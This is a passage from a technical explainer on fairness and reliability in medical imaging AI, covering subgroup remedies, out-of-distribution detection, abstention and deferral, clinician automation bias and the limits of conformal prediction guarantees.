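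Training a model to treat groups equally can make it worse for one of them, even if no one intends this. Developers often look for the most accurate model that meets the equality requirement. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such predictions. The way to equalize the groups with the least loss of accuracy is therefore often to improve results for one group and worsen them for the other until they match.

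Zhang and colleagues tried three methods that penalise differences between groups in chest X-ray diagnosis. As they increased the penalty, the gaps eventually closed, but the AUROC dropped sharply, and any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. Yang and colleagues searched through many models and found ways to close gaps with a much smaller loss of AUROC. But a similar AUROC does not rule out levelling down, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold used for diagnosis.

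Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes defensible. It can be fair when groups compete for something scarce, such as university places. A developer might also withhold a system's better performance for one group to press the buyer to wait for a version that works for everyone. Neither argument fits cancer detection well, since finding one person's cancer does not usually prevent a doctor from finding another's. The first argument is stronger if a clinic has a fixed number of follow-up scans.

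Their alternative is a minimum standard for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 80%. Developers may then make one group's results worse only if this is necessary to improve another's. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also combines equality with a minimum for each group to rule out levelling down. Results can still differ between groups above the minimum, and someone has to decide how high to set it.

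A standard is also hard to enforce in a group with few patients, because holding back cases to check it leaves fewer for training. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) addresses this with 21 models that share one pretrained image network. Each model holds back a different part of the data, so every case helps to train some models and check others. Each model also estimates the patient's group from the image, and the researchers combine that estimate with the disease score so that sensitivity reaches the required minimum in every group. A vote among the 21 models then decides the final prediction.

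Voting helps only if the individual models are good enough. If three models each have 70% sensitivity in a group and make independent errors, a majority vote raises sensitivity to 78%. If each has 40%, the vote lowers it to 35%. Models trained on similar data share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller in practice.

The developers must also aim above the minimum, because a result on a few patients may be partly luck. To reach a sensitivity of k on new test data, Rystrøm and colleagues give the sensitivity that the model needs on the held-back cases:

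k + z × √(k(1 − k) × (1/m + 1/n))

Here m and n are the numbers of diseased patients from the group in the held-back and test data, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the minimum is 70%, the model must reach 84% with 60 of these patients in each dataset, or 74% with 600 in each.

Rystrøm and colleagues tested the method on skin images in which the smallest group had 60 positive cases. They set minimum sensitivities from 50% to 100% and averaged the best accuracy each method could achieve. The average was 68% for their method, 57% for an ordinary group of voting models and 51% for a single ordinary model. The minimum standard can therefore be met with few patients, but overall accuracy remains modest.

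### Giving the model patient attributes

Doctors take a patient's age, sex and medical history into account when they read an image. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, built a system called HyperAdapt that does something similar. A small network converts the patient's attributes into offsets, which the system adds to the parameters of a pretrained image model:

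parameters for this patient = shared parameters + offsets(patient attributes)

All patients therefore share most of the model, unlike when developers train a separate model for each group. The offsets have to be simple, or the small network would memorise the training patients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, HyperAdapt can build the million offsets by multiplying two narrow tables that contain 8,000 numbers in total. On one set of skin images, this compact version was 56.3% accurate, compared with 52.2% for the unmodified model and 51.8% when the researchers generated every offset directly.

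That set contains 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions, and the only attribute was skin type. Xu and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. It rose by 4.9 points for dark skin and 3.5 points for light skin, which narrowed the gap. In a second set of 2,298 skin images with up to 26 attributes per patient, average sensitivity across the diagnoses rose from 57% to 63%. The gains were smaller on photographs of the retina.

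A better image model can improve accuracy more than the attributes do. On the larger set of skin images, replacing the image network with a newer design raised accuracy from 52.2% to 60.7% without any offsets, and adding the offsets raised it to 63.5%. The researchers trained and tested on different parts of the same datasets, so the gains may not transfer to other hospitals. For example, if a disease is common among older patients at one hospital, the offsets could learn that local pattern and cause errors elsewhere.

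### Collecting or generating more cases

Collecting more data from the groups a system serves worst adds information that reweighting cannot supply, but it is slow and expensive when those groups are rare. Developers have therefore tried generating images instead.

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained an image generator on about 68,000 chest X-rays and their reports. They then used it to make 565,154 synthetic X-rays showing the same findings in patients of different sexes and races. Diagnostic models trained first on these and then on about 66,000 real X-rays did better than models trained on a mix of the two. Across collections from five institutions, training in this order gave an AUROC that was on average 6.5% higher than training on real X-rays alone, and the gap in missed disease between groups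 was 19.3% smaller.

Large gaps remained between groups defined by sex and age. At the hospital that supplied the training images, the gap in missed disease fell from 61 to 52 percentage points. In the Spanish collection, the gap in AUROC grew slightly. The study did not compare the balanced synthetic set with an unbalanced one of the same size, so the improvement may come from the number of images rather than their balance.

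The quality of synthetic images depends on the real images the generator learns from. The generator learned from only 2,452 real X-rays of Asian patients and produced far fewer acceptable images for them than for other groups. At the original hospital, AUROC improved significantly for all eight groups defined by sex and race except Asian women. The researchers kept diseases as common in the synthetic data as in the real data, so they did not test whether the method helps with rare diseases.

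Large pretrained models can reduce the number of real cases developers need. A model first trained on the synthetic images needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. But pretraining does not guarantee equal results. Models trained on X-rays and reports still missed disease more often in Black women.

### Which remedies need group labels

| Remedy | Most useful when | Group labels for training or tuning | Group labels for each new patient |
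|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | The groups isolate a known shortcut | Yes | No |
| Reweighting or oversampling | A group is small but has enough varied cases | Yes | No |
| Removing group information | The model uses group membership as a shortcut | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds | Ranking is good but scores run low in one group | Yes | Yes |
| Patient attributes | The disease looks different in different patients | Yes | Yes, though HyperAdapt tolerates gaps |
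| Targeted collection | The model has seen too few such patients | Yes, to know whom to recruit | No |
| Synthetic images | The generator has enough real examples | Yes | No |

Hospitals often lack labels for which group each patient belongs to, particularly for race, and nobody can label a group that hasn't been discovered yet. Algorithms that find groups can supply substitute labels. The Bern team used this approach to try to improve results for patients with pacemakers.

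Few developers have tested any of these remedies in clinical use. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that reads ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Only 11 compared accuracy between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points. None of the 78 set a fairness standard in advance or tested a remedy prospectively.

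## Recognising an unusual patient at the moment of use

Training does not remove every weakness, so developers add checks that run whenever the system receives a new case. These assess whether the input is usable, whether it resembles the training data and how confident the model is. The system then either answers or abstains.

A man may, for example, come to a clinic with a pink lump on his forearm that is an amelanotic melanoma, a rare melanoma that lacks the usual dark pigment and can look like a harmless growth of blood vessels. Nobody in the clinic knows yet that he is a tail case when a nurse photographs the lump for a program trained on many harmless growths and hardly any melanomas of this kind.

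### Rejecting unusable images

An input check looks for faults that would make any answer unreliable, such as blur, darkness or a missing piece of anatomy. It can also test whether the patient is eligible. The developers of the hip-fracture model left out X-rays showing metal implants, so their program could refuse such images. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial run of automated eligibility checks at 12 screening sites in London. These rules are simple and dependable, but they catch only the kinds of unusual patient that the developers thought of. The man would pass these checks because he is an adult and his photograph is sharp.

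A strict quality check can also reject many of the images taken in working clinics, as Google found when it took an eye-screening program to Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the program to look for diabetic retinopathy (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Nurses had previously sent their photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take ten weeks. The program could give one in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory. But it was trained on high-quality images and rejected any below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

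Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected images looked healthy and the appointments were unnecessary, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures. Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so an unnecessary referral also took an appointment that someone else needed.

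The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records and decided whether a visit was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A person may still be able to read an image that the program cannot use. Google funded its Thai studies and employed or paid most of their authors, but *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (2023) calls the field study candid about its difficulties. Google says the program has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

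Rejection rates also depend on who takes the image. *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that a program rejected 17.5% of images in Uganda and 2.6% in Bangladesh. The study attributes the difference to weaker preparation and supervision of the Ugandan staff, and the rate there fell after more training. Patients at the clinics with the fewest resources can therefore be the least likely to get an answer.

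### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs that differ from those a model learned from. One way uses the model's internal features, the list of numbers into which it converts each image before it gives a diagnosis. Developers record where the training images lie in this feature space and measure how far away a new image falls. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

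distance² = smallest value, over all diagnoses k, of (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

Here f is the new image's list of features, μₖ is the average list for training images with diagnosis k, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For only two features that vary independently, the squared distance is calculated by dividing each difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. If an image is 2 units from the average on both features, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.2, the squared distance is 4 + 100 = 104. Almost all of this comes from the second feature, because the training images hardly differ on that feature.

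A photograph of the clinic's floor would probably lie far from every diagnosis, but the man's photograph lies close to one, because his pink melanoma shares most of its features with a harmless growth of blood vessels. The network learned features that separate the diagnoses in its training data. If those features leave out the subtle signs that distinguish his melanoma, no distance calculated from them can detect it.

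### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest measure of confidence is the top predicted probability. The network gives each diagnosis a raw score z, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

confidence = the largest pₖ

If the man's photograph scores 5 for a harmless vascular growth, 1 for an ordinary mole and 0 for melanoma, the probabilities are 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, and the diagnosis with the highest probability is wrong. The formula always divides 100% among the diagnoses the program was trained on, leaving nothing for "none of these". The program will therefore label a disease missing from the training data as one of those diagnoses, often with a high probability.

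Developers can also train several models and measure how much they disagree. If M models give probabilities pₘ with an average of p̄, then:

disagreement = √[Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)² ÷ M]

Suppose five models put the man's risk of melanoma at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 85%. Their disagreement, measured as the standard deviation, is 28 percentage points, and a sensible system would refer him. If all five wrongly put his risk near 1%, the disagreement is close to zero.

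Agreement between models can be misleading when they share training data. The ovarian cancer study by Barreñada and colleagues showed that models that differ only in their random sample of patients can agree closely on someone for whom another reasonable model would give a very different answer. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Because all those runs come from the same training, their agreement can be misleading in the same way.

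### What the benchmarks found

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 14 medical datasets. They trained one model to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides, one to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery and one to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. They then added images the models had not been built for. Some were completely different from the training images, such as scans of the heart. The harder ones were similar to the training images, such as cells from another type of cancer or brains damaged by a stroke.

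The table gives average results for the close relatives. AUROC here is the chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The last column assumes a threshold that lets 95% of familiar images through.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC | Unfamiliar images that also get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Mahalanobis distance in many layers of the network | 0.96 | 12% |
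| ViM | Unusual features combined with the raw scores | 0.81 | 49% |
| MDS | Mahalanobis distance in one late layer | 0.79 | 51% |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training images | 0.72 | 63% |
| Top predicted probability | Confidence | 0.53 | 92% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Confidence averaged over repeated runs | 0.53 | 92% |

The two confidence-based methods were barely better than guessing. When the model labelled a surgical instrument a "grasper", it gave that answer an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which showed different instruments. The unfamiliar instruments had features close to those of graspers, which made the model more confident. Confidence-based methods did better on everyday photographs, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn against using those results to choose a method for medical use.

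Gutbrod and colleagues call the 0.96 for MDSEns potentially misleading. MDSEns uses the network's early layers, which respond to basic properties such as edges and colours, and these often change with the scanner. It separated the images almost perfectly when the cells came from another species, laboratory and scanner, but did much worse when only the type of cell differed. The second test is closer to the case of the man with the melanoma, whose photograph comes from the same camera as everyone else's. MDSEns also had the advantage of using examples of unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) isolates the problem of unfamiliar diseases by leaving some diseases out of the training data and taking the test images from the same source.

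Even a good detector produces many false alarms when unusual patients are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients are unusual, and the threshold leaves 95% of the ordinary patients unflagged. With the rates in the table, MDSEns would flag about nine of the ten unusual patients, along with about 500 ordinary ones. The top predicted probability would flag about one of the ten, with the same number of false alarms.

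Many of those 500 referrals would be unnecessary, and so might some of the nine, because a model can read some unfamiliar images correctly. For example, it can often correctly read an X-ray with slightly low contrast. The clinic needs to know how likely the model is to make an error, but distance from the training data only measures how unusual an image is.

### Deciding when not to answer

To turn a score into a decision, developers choose a threshold t, and the system abstains whenever its confidence is lower. (Some systems instead refer a patient when a conformal prediction set, which the next section explains, contains more than one diagnosis.) Each threshold gives two numbers:

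answer rate = share of cases with a confidence of at least t

error = share of those answered cases that the system gets wrong

Plotting error against answer rate for every threshold gives a curve. If confident answers are right more often, error falls as the system answers fewer cases, and the hospital can choose a point on the curve. But a small group of patients can have a very different curve that doesn't show up in the curve for all patients.

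Suppose a system tests 1,000 patients, 950 from a large group and 50 from a small one:

| Answer rate | Error, all patients | Error, large group | Error, small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 950 (7%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 90% | 65 of 900 (7%) | 40 of 860 (5%) | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| 80% | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 770 (3%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

Abstaining on a fifth of patients halved the overall error rate but raised the small group's from 60% to 67%. The system declined to diagnose 20 people in the small group, and would have been right about ten of them and wrong about the other ten. Abstaining therefore removed half of the group's correct diagnoses but only a third of its wrong ones. An auditor who looked only at answer rates, 81% in the large group and 60% in the small one, might conclude that the abstention threshold protects the small group.

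Abstaining reduced the number of wrong answers in the small group from 30 to 20. It can never add wrong answers, so the group benefits if clinicians correctly diagnose the patients the system declines to diagnose. The danger is to the 30 patients who still get an answer, because two-thirds of those answers are wrong and a doctor who knows only that the system is wrong 5% of the time has no reason to doubt them.

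Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. As they raised the confidence threshold on five datasets with known shortcuts, average accuracy improved in all five. But on the celebrity photographs used to test worst-group training, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model answered less often. On a language task, accuracy rose in every group, but unevenly. At an answer rate of 50%, it had risen from 65% to 75% in the worst group, compared with 77% to 95% in the next worst.

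In one dataset of 156,848 chest X-rays, the model's task was to detect fluid around the lung. A drainage tube can become a shortcut for this diagnosis, as it did for a collapsed lung. As the model made predictions on fewer cases, accuracy in the worst-performing group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical system that made the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but distributed them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse than this system on the worst-performing group.

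This happens because a shortcut produces confident errors. If a model treats a tube as strong evidence of fluid, it also treats the absence of a tube as strong evidence of no fluid, so it clears an ill patient with high confidence. Jones and colleagues scored each case by the model's confidence, counting it as positive if the model was right and negative if it was wrong. They proved that when a group's scores form a symmetrical shape like a bell curve, abstention makes the remaining answers more accurate if the model was right more than half the time before abstaining at all, and less accurate if it wasn't, as in the small group above.

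Developers should therefore close the accuracy gap between groups before they let a model abstain. When Jones and colleagues used worst-group training to bring the groups to similar accuracy, abstention improved accuracy in every group. Worst-group training again requires group labels during training.

### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold ignores whether the clinician will do any better. Learning to defer is a method that takes this into account by training a second program, often called a rejector, on past cases that both the model and clinicians have read. In its simplest form, it hands a case over when:

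chance the model is wrong > chance the clinician is wrong + cost of the clinician's time

If the model has a 10% chance of error, the clinician has a 4% chance, and the hospital counts a clinician's reading as equivalent to 3 percentage points of error, the case goes to the clinician because 4 plus 3 is less than 10. If the clinician's chance of error were 8%, the total would be 11 and the case would stay with the model.

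CoDoC learns this kind of rule from the confidence score alone. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that in tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis, it improved specificity and required fewer human readings than clinicians working without it. It can learn that clinicians do better than the model within a certain range of scores, but it can't distinguish the man with melanoma from the many patients with harmless growths who also score 97.6%.

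Researchers have mostly tested learned deferral with simulated doctors. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real readings from a set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had each read with and without AI help. Accuracy across 14 findings was 92.0% for the AI alone, 91.9% for the radiologists alone and 92.3% for radiologists with AI help. Standard deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached only 92.0%. Adding a third choice, a radiologist who sees the AI's reading, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

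This is a large gain, but it is weak evidence that the rejector can recognise unusual patients. The radiologists had read different combinations of images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers and treated them as a single reader's. The rejector also did as well with only the name of the finding in question as with any other input they gave it. With only that input, it makes the same choice about a given finding for every patient. It can learn that radiologists are better at fractures, for example, but not that one patient's fracture looks strange. Adding image features either lowered the accuracy of the best design or did not improve it. A larger dataset might change that, although rare cases would still supply few examples of the model failing where a doctor succeeds.

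### Whether clinicians catch the errors

When the system declines a case, the clinician diagnoses the patient without its advice. If it instead gives a confident wrong answer, the clinician sees that answer or, if the system is autonomous, never sees the case. Safety plans that keep a "human in the loop" depend on clinicians noticing wrong answers. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, give reason to doubt that they will.

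In the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The drop may not be as large in practice, because no real product was involved and a system that was wrong that often would probably lose its users' trust. Warning users may not be enough to prevent these errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

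Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong (9.6 points less for students). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the 13.4-point gain and 4.8-point loss give an average gain of about 11.6 points, but the patients the AI gets wrong would still have been better off without it.

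A clinician can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainees who categorised breast images and then chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate.

Training doctors about AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using and questioning AI tools. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according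 to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given only sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors averaged 73.3%. These averages cover all six cases, so the gap was probably larger on the three with flawed suggestions.

The harm was less certain in a Spanish simulation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients who had difficult conditions. The doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of doctors' first diagnoses matched its suggestion, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. At least one author was affiliated with the company that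 makes the assistant.

Doctors in the control group, who could not see the assistant's suggestions, gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 38.8% of the consultations where it was wrong. The same symptoms often misled both the doctors and the assistant, so a doctor's agreement was weak evidence that the assistant was right.

The Thai eye-screening programme also shows the risk of relying on specialists. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients, and specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The program detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease and the specialists 84.8%. If their errors were independent and a positive result from either led to a referral, together they would miss only 1.3%. Shared causes of error, such as poor images or subtle disease, would raise that figure.

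Some evidence also favours human review. In many breast-screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers' decisions after a first reading by AI or by a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading, so these readers were evidently willing to overrule the software. However, they also dismissed a few cancers that it had correctly flagged, and final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), largely because the AI raised more false alarms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), AI as the second reader, with people settling disagreements, was not inferior to two human readers.

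*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) summarises a review of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. People with AI help did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Human review is therefore reasonable as general support for diagnosis, but a much weaker defence against confident errors in rare cases. In most of these experiments the advice was wrong in a large share of cases, whereas someone who sees thousands of correct answers before a wrong one has less reason to be on guard.

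More information helps clinicians only if it lets them distinguish good advice from bad. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but do not reliably improve their ability to tell whether it is correct.

A warning specific to each case worked better in a follow-up to the Pakistani trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 doctors on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

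The traffic light relies on disagreement between models. The test suited it because the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. In real use, models can make the same error, as when all seven chatbots in the study by Sharma and colleagues missed the same hip fracture. If the other models also mistook the man's melanoma for a harmless growth, his doctor would see a green light.

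## Statistical guarantees and how far they reach

Doctors cannot tell from a confidence score or a green light how often a program is right. Conformal prediction addresses this by turning a model's output into a set of diagnoses, or a range of values, that contains the correct answer at a rate the developers choose, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or range contains the correct answer. The method works with any trained model without retraining it.

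### Split conformal prediction with 99 cases

Suppose the developers of the skin program want 90% coverage and have 99 photographs with known diagnoses that they did not use in training. These are the calibration cases. The developers run the program on each one and calculate a score:

score = 1 − probability the program gave to the true diagnosis

They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.80, the set for each new patient contains every diagnosis that scores 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 20%. A patient with probabilities of 55% for an ordinary mole, 30% for melanoma and 15% for a harmless vascular growth gets the set "mole or melanoma".

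With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the general rule is:

rank of the cutoff = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new patient comes from the same source as the calibration patients, the score for the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis.

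The procedure also works for predicting numbers. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The score is then the distance between the predicted and actual values, and the range extends by the cutoff distance on either side of the prediction.

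The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model or the disease, and a poor model produces larger sets. It requires new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. Patients from another hospital, or from the same hospital after it buys a new scanner, may not meet this condition. The guarantee also defines the true diagnosis by the calibration labels, including any errors in them.

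The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a formula for how far coverage can fall below that average with a single sample. With 99 calibration cases, about one sample in 20 produces a cutoff whose true coverage is below 85%. Using more cases reduces this risk.

### What 90% coverage allows

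The algorithm gave the man with the pink melanoma a 97.6% probability of a harmless vascular growth and a 0.7% probability of melanoma. With a cutoff of 0.80, his prediction set contains only the harmless growth. The guarantee still holds, because he can be one of the 10% of patients whose sets omit the correct diagnosis.

All of those misses can fall in one group. If a group makes up 10% of patients and its sets never contain the truth, while everyone else's always do, then:

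0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

This average over all patients is called marginal coverage, and the rate within one group is called subgroup coverage. As with sensitivity, the errors could be concentrated in one group, so a 90% target guarantees only 80% coverage for a group containing half the patients and no coverage for a group containing 10% or less. Barber and colleagues point out that the blood-pressure ranges could meet their overall target even if they were wrong for every patient under 25.

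Real failures are less extreme. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker of the German Cancer Research Center applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven skin conditions, using 500 calibration images. The prediction sets met their overall coverage target, but they included the correct diagnosis more often than required for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and less often than required for the other six, including melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in hospital records, where standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but less in several clinically important groups.

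Some systems treat a set with a single diagnosis as a confident answer and abstain otherwise. Mehrtens and colleagues warn against this use because the coverage guarantee does not apply separately to sets of each size. Suppose a test has two possible results, "disease" and "no disease". It could reach 90% coverage by giving one correct answer to 80% of patients, one wrong answer to 10% and both answers to the other 10%. It could also reach 90% by giving both answers to 90% of patients and one wrong answer to the rest, in which case all the sets with one answer would be wrong. In practice, the model's predictions tend to be more accurate for patients who get one answer, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

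### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

Patients would rather have a guarantee of 90% coverage for people exactly like themselves. Vovk, building on an argument by Lei and Wasserman, proved that without further assumptions, any method that provides this guarantee must produce prediction sets too large to be useful.

Suppose a woman's blood tests are recorded to so many decimal places that no earlier patient matches her exactly. Suppose also that there is a second world, which differs from ours only in that everyone whose results are extremely close to hers has leukaemia. If "extremely close" is narrow enough, a sample of patients will almost certainly include none of these people. The calibration data then look the same in both worlds, so the method has to treat her the same way in both. In the second world, her set must contain leukaemia at least 90% of the time, so it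 must contain leukaemia about that often in our world too, even if she is healthy.

The same argument works for any other diagnosis, so every possible diagnosis must appear in her set at least 90% of the time. With seven skin conditions, the average set would contain at least 6.3 of them. For a numerical result, the imagined patients' values can be spread over any range, however wide, so the predicted range must be infinitely wide on average. A method can meet the requirement by ignoring the patient and listing every diagnosis 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

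The proof does not apply when many patients share exactly the same inputs. A model with only three yes-or-no risk factors divides patients into eight groups, and developers can calibrate each group separately. The proof also does not apply if similar patients can be assumed to have similar outcomes. Under that assumption, some methods come close to individual coverage with enough data. But a rare disease that looks like a common one, such as the man's melanoma, violates that assumption.

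Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to raise marginal coverage to 99.5%, so that only 0.5% of patients have prediction sets that omit the correct diagnosis. Even if all of those patients belong to one group of 10%, coverage in that group is still 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

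The extra width depends on how the model's errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is 43% wider than a 95% range. Protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of patients would require 99.95% coverage, and the range would be 78% wider. Large errors are often more common in medical forecasts than in a bell curve, which makes the extra width greater. The developers would also need at least 1,999 calibration cases to calculate a 99.95% range at all. The practical alternative is to specify in advance which groups to protect.

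### Calibrating within each group

Developers can run the procedure separately for each group, for example with one cutoff for men and another for women, so that each group has its own guarantee. If they group patients by diagnosis, they can guarantee that at least 90% of melanoma patients will have melanoma in their sets, which amounts to a guarantee about sensitivity. Vovk demonstrated the effect of separate cutoffs on a spam filter with a 5% error target. With one cutoff, the sets omitted the correct label for 3.6% of ordinary emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate cutoffs, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

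But melanoma patients are themselves a mixed group. If fewer than 10% of melanomas are pink, the melanoma guarantee can hold even if the sets miss every pink one.

Each group also needs enough calibration cases to give a finite range. The minimum is nine cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With 18 cases, for example, 95% coverage would require the score ranked 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. The group has only 18 scores, so the only valid range is infinite.

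Some developers avoid infinite ranges by using the largest score in the group. If the group has n patients, a new patient's score is equally likely to take any of n + 1 places in the ranking, and the range fails only if that score ranks highest. Coverage is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 80% for a group of four and 50% for a group of one, whatever the stated target.

Even 19 cases give an unreliable cutoff, since about one group of that size in 20 would have true coverage below 85%. With 99 cases, about one group in 20 would have true coverage below 91%. Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100, but that many cases are difficult to collect for rare diseases and for combinations of attributes. In the earlier example of 1,024 combinations, even the minimum of 19 cases each would require 19,456 cases. Mehrtens and colleagues question whether developers with that much data should use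 it for calibration or for improving the model.

### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (August 2026), Zhong, Wang and colleagues tested how these problems affect predictions for people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They used two research cohorts, ADNI (400 people) and OASIS-3 (658 people). Two forecasting models used data from a single visit to predict signs of the disease one, two and four years later, including protein deposits, brain changes and memory test scores. A prediction counted as covered only if every measurement fell within its predicted range.

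The researchers examined nine attributes in ADNI and eight in OASIS-3. For each attribute with a known direction of risk, they chose the highest-risk group before looking at the results. With two models and two coverage targets, this gave 17 × 2 × 2 = 68 combinations. In 57 of them, the high-risk group was under-covered.

The 57 failures cover two standard methods, one using the same cutoff for everyone and the other a separate cutoff for each group, which fail for different reasons. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 to the common cutoff. But in its later results, the common cutoff under-covered 44% of high-risk groups (about 30 of 68), and separate cutoffs under-covered 71% (about 48). The 57 are apparently all the combinations in which at least one of the two methods fell short.

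The table shows three of the ADNI groups, using one of the two forecasting models.

| High-risk group | Target | Common cutoff | Separate cutoffs | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
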